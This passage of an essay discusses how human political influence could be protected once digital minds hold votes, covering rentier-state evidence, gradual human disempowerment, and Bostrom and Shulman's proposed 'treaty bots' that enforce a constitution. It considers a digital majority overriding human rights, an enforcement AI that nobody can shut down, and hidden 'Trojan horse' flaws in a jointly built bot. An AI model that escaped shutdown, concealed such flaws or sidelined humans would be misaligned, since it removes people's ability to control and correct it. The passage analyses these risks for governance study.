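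As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and can therefore ignore their citizens. This evidence is contested, since Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, and Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that growing dependence on resources didn't generally make countries less democratic. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and even an oil state needs people to run it, so there is no example yet of what happens when a government can do without them.

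Another criticism is that these accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in several of them. The criticism is weaker here because a country with 900 million digital citizens would already have most of the technology the argument requires.

Humans might use ownership to replace the leverage they lose as workers, for instance by holding a large share of the computers that digital minds run on. But property rights, like reserved seats, depend on courts and police, so a majority that could ignore the seats could probably ignore human property rights as well. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow humans' loss of influence, but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

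### AIs that enforce the guarantee

Bostrom and Shulman suggest a form of enforcement that wouldn't depend on human strength. They think engineers could build "treaty bots", AIs committed to enforcing a permanent treaty or constitution, including one that protects minority rights. Exact copying would give every bot the same commitment. They see a strong need for stability because, if wars and expropriations continued at their historical rate but sped up to digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. If political life ran a hundred times faster, for example, a half-life of sixteen years would shrink to about two months.

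A treaty bot might control the official register of laws and refuse to enter any bill that lacked the required human votes. If a majority ignored the register, the bot would need physical power to stop it, such as control of the government's electricity or of armed robots. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to jointly supervise any autonomous security force. Letting those supervisors switch the bot off would also let a majority that gained control of them do so, but denying them that power would leave everyone subject to a bot that nobody could shut down.

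Humans would also have to know that the bot would really act in their interest. Bostrom and Shulman consider two ways for parties who distrust each other to get a bot they can both trust. They could build it together, but this fails if one party can hide a flaw (a "Trojan horse") that the other can't detect. Or the less capable party could design the bot and the more capable one inspect it, but the less capable party may be unable to design one that is good enough. Humans would probably be the less capable party in both cases. They could build the bot with engineers they trusted before digital minds got the vote, but those engineers would almost certainly rely on AI tools.

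A treaty bot that worked perfectly could be worse than one that failed if it enforced a bad rule. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that perfect enforcement by AI agents could obstruct attempts to reform the law. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI could help a world government's constitution last for an extremely long time if that government had no rivals. In March 1861, the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that treaty bots could enforce tyranny as well as minority rights, and they advise against making many specific permanent choices early.

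Having the bot enforce a procedure would be less dangerous than having it enforce fixed terms. Its only instruction could be that the human seats can't change without human voters' consent, which would leave humans and digital minds free to renegotiate whenever both wanted. Digital citizens with a just complaint about the seats would still have to persuade the voters who benefit from them.
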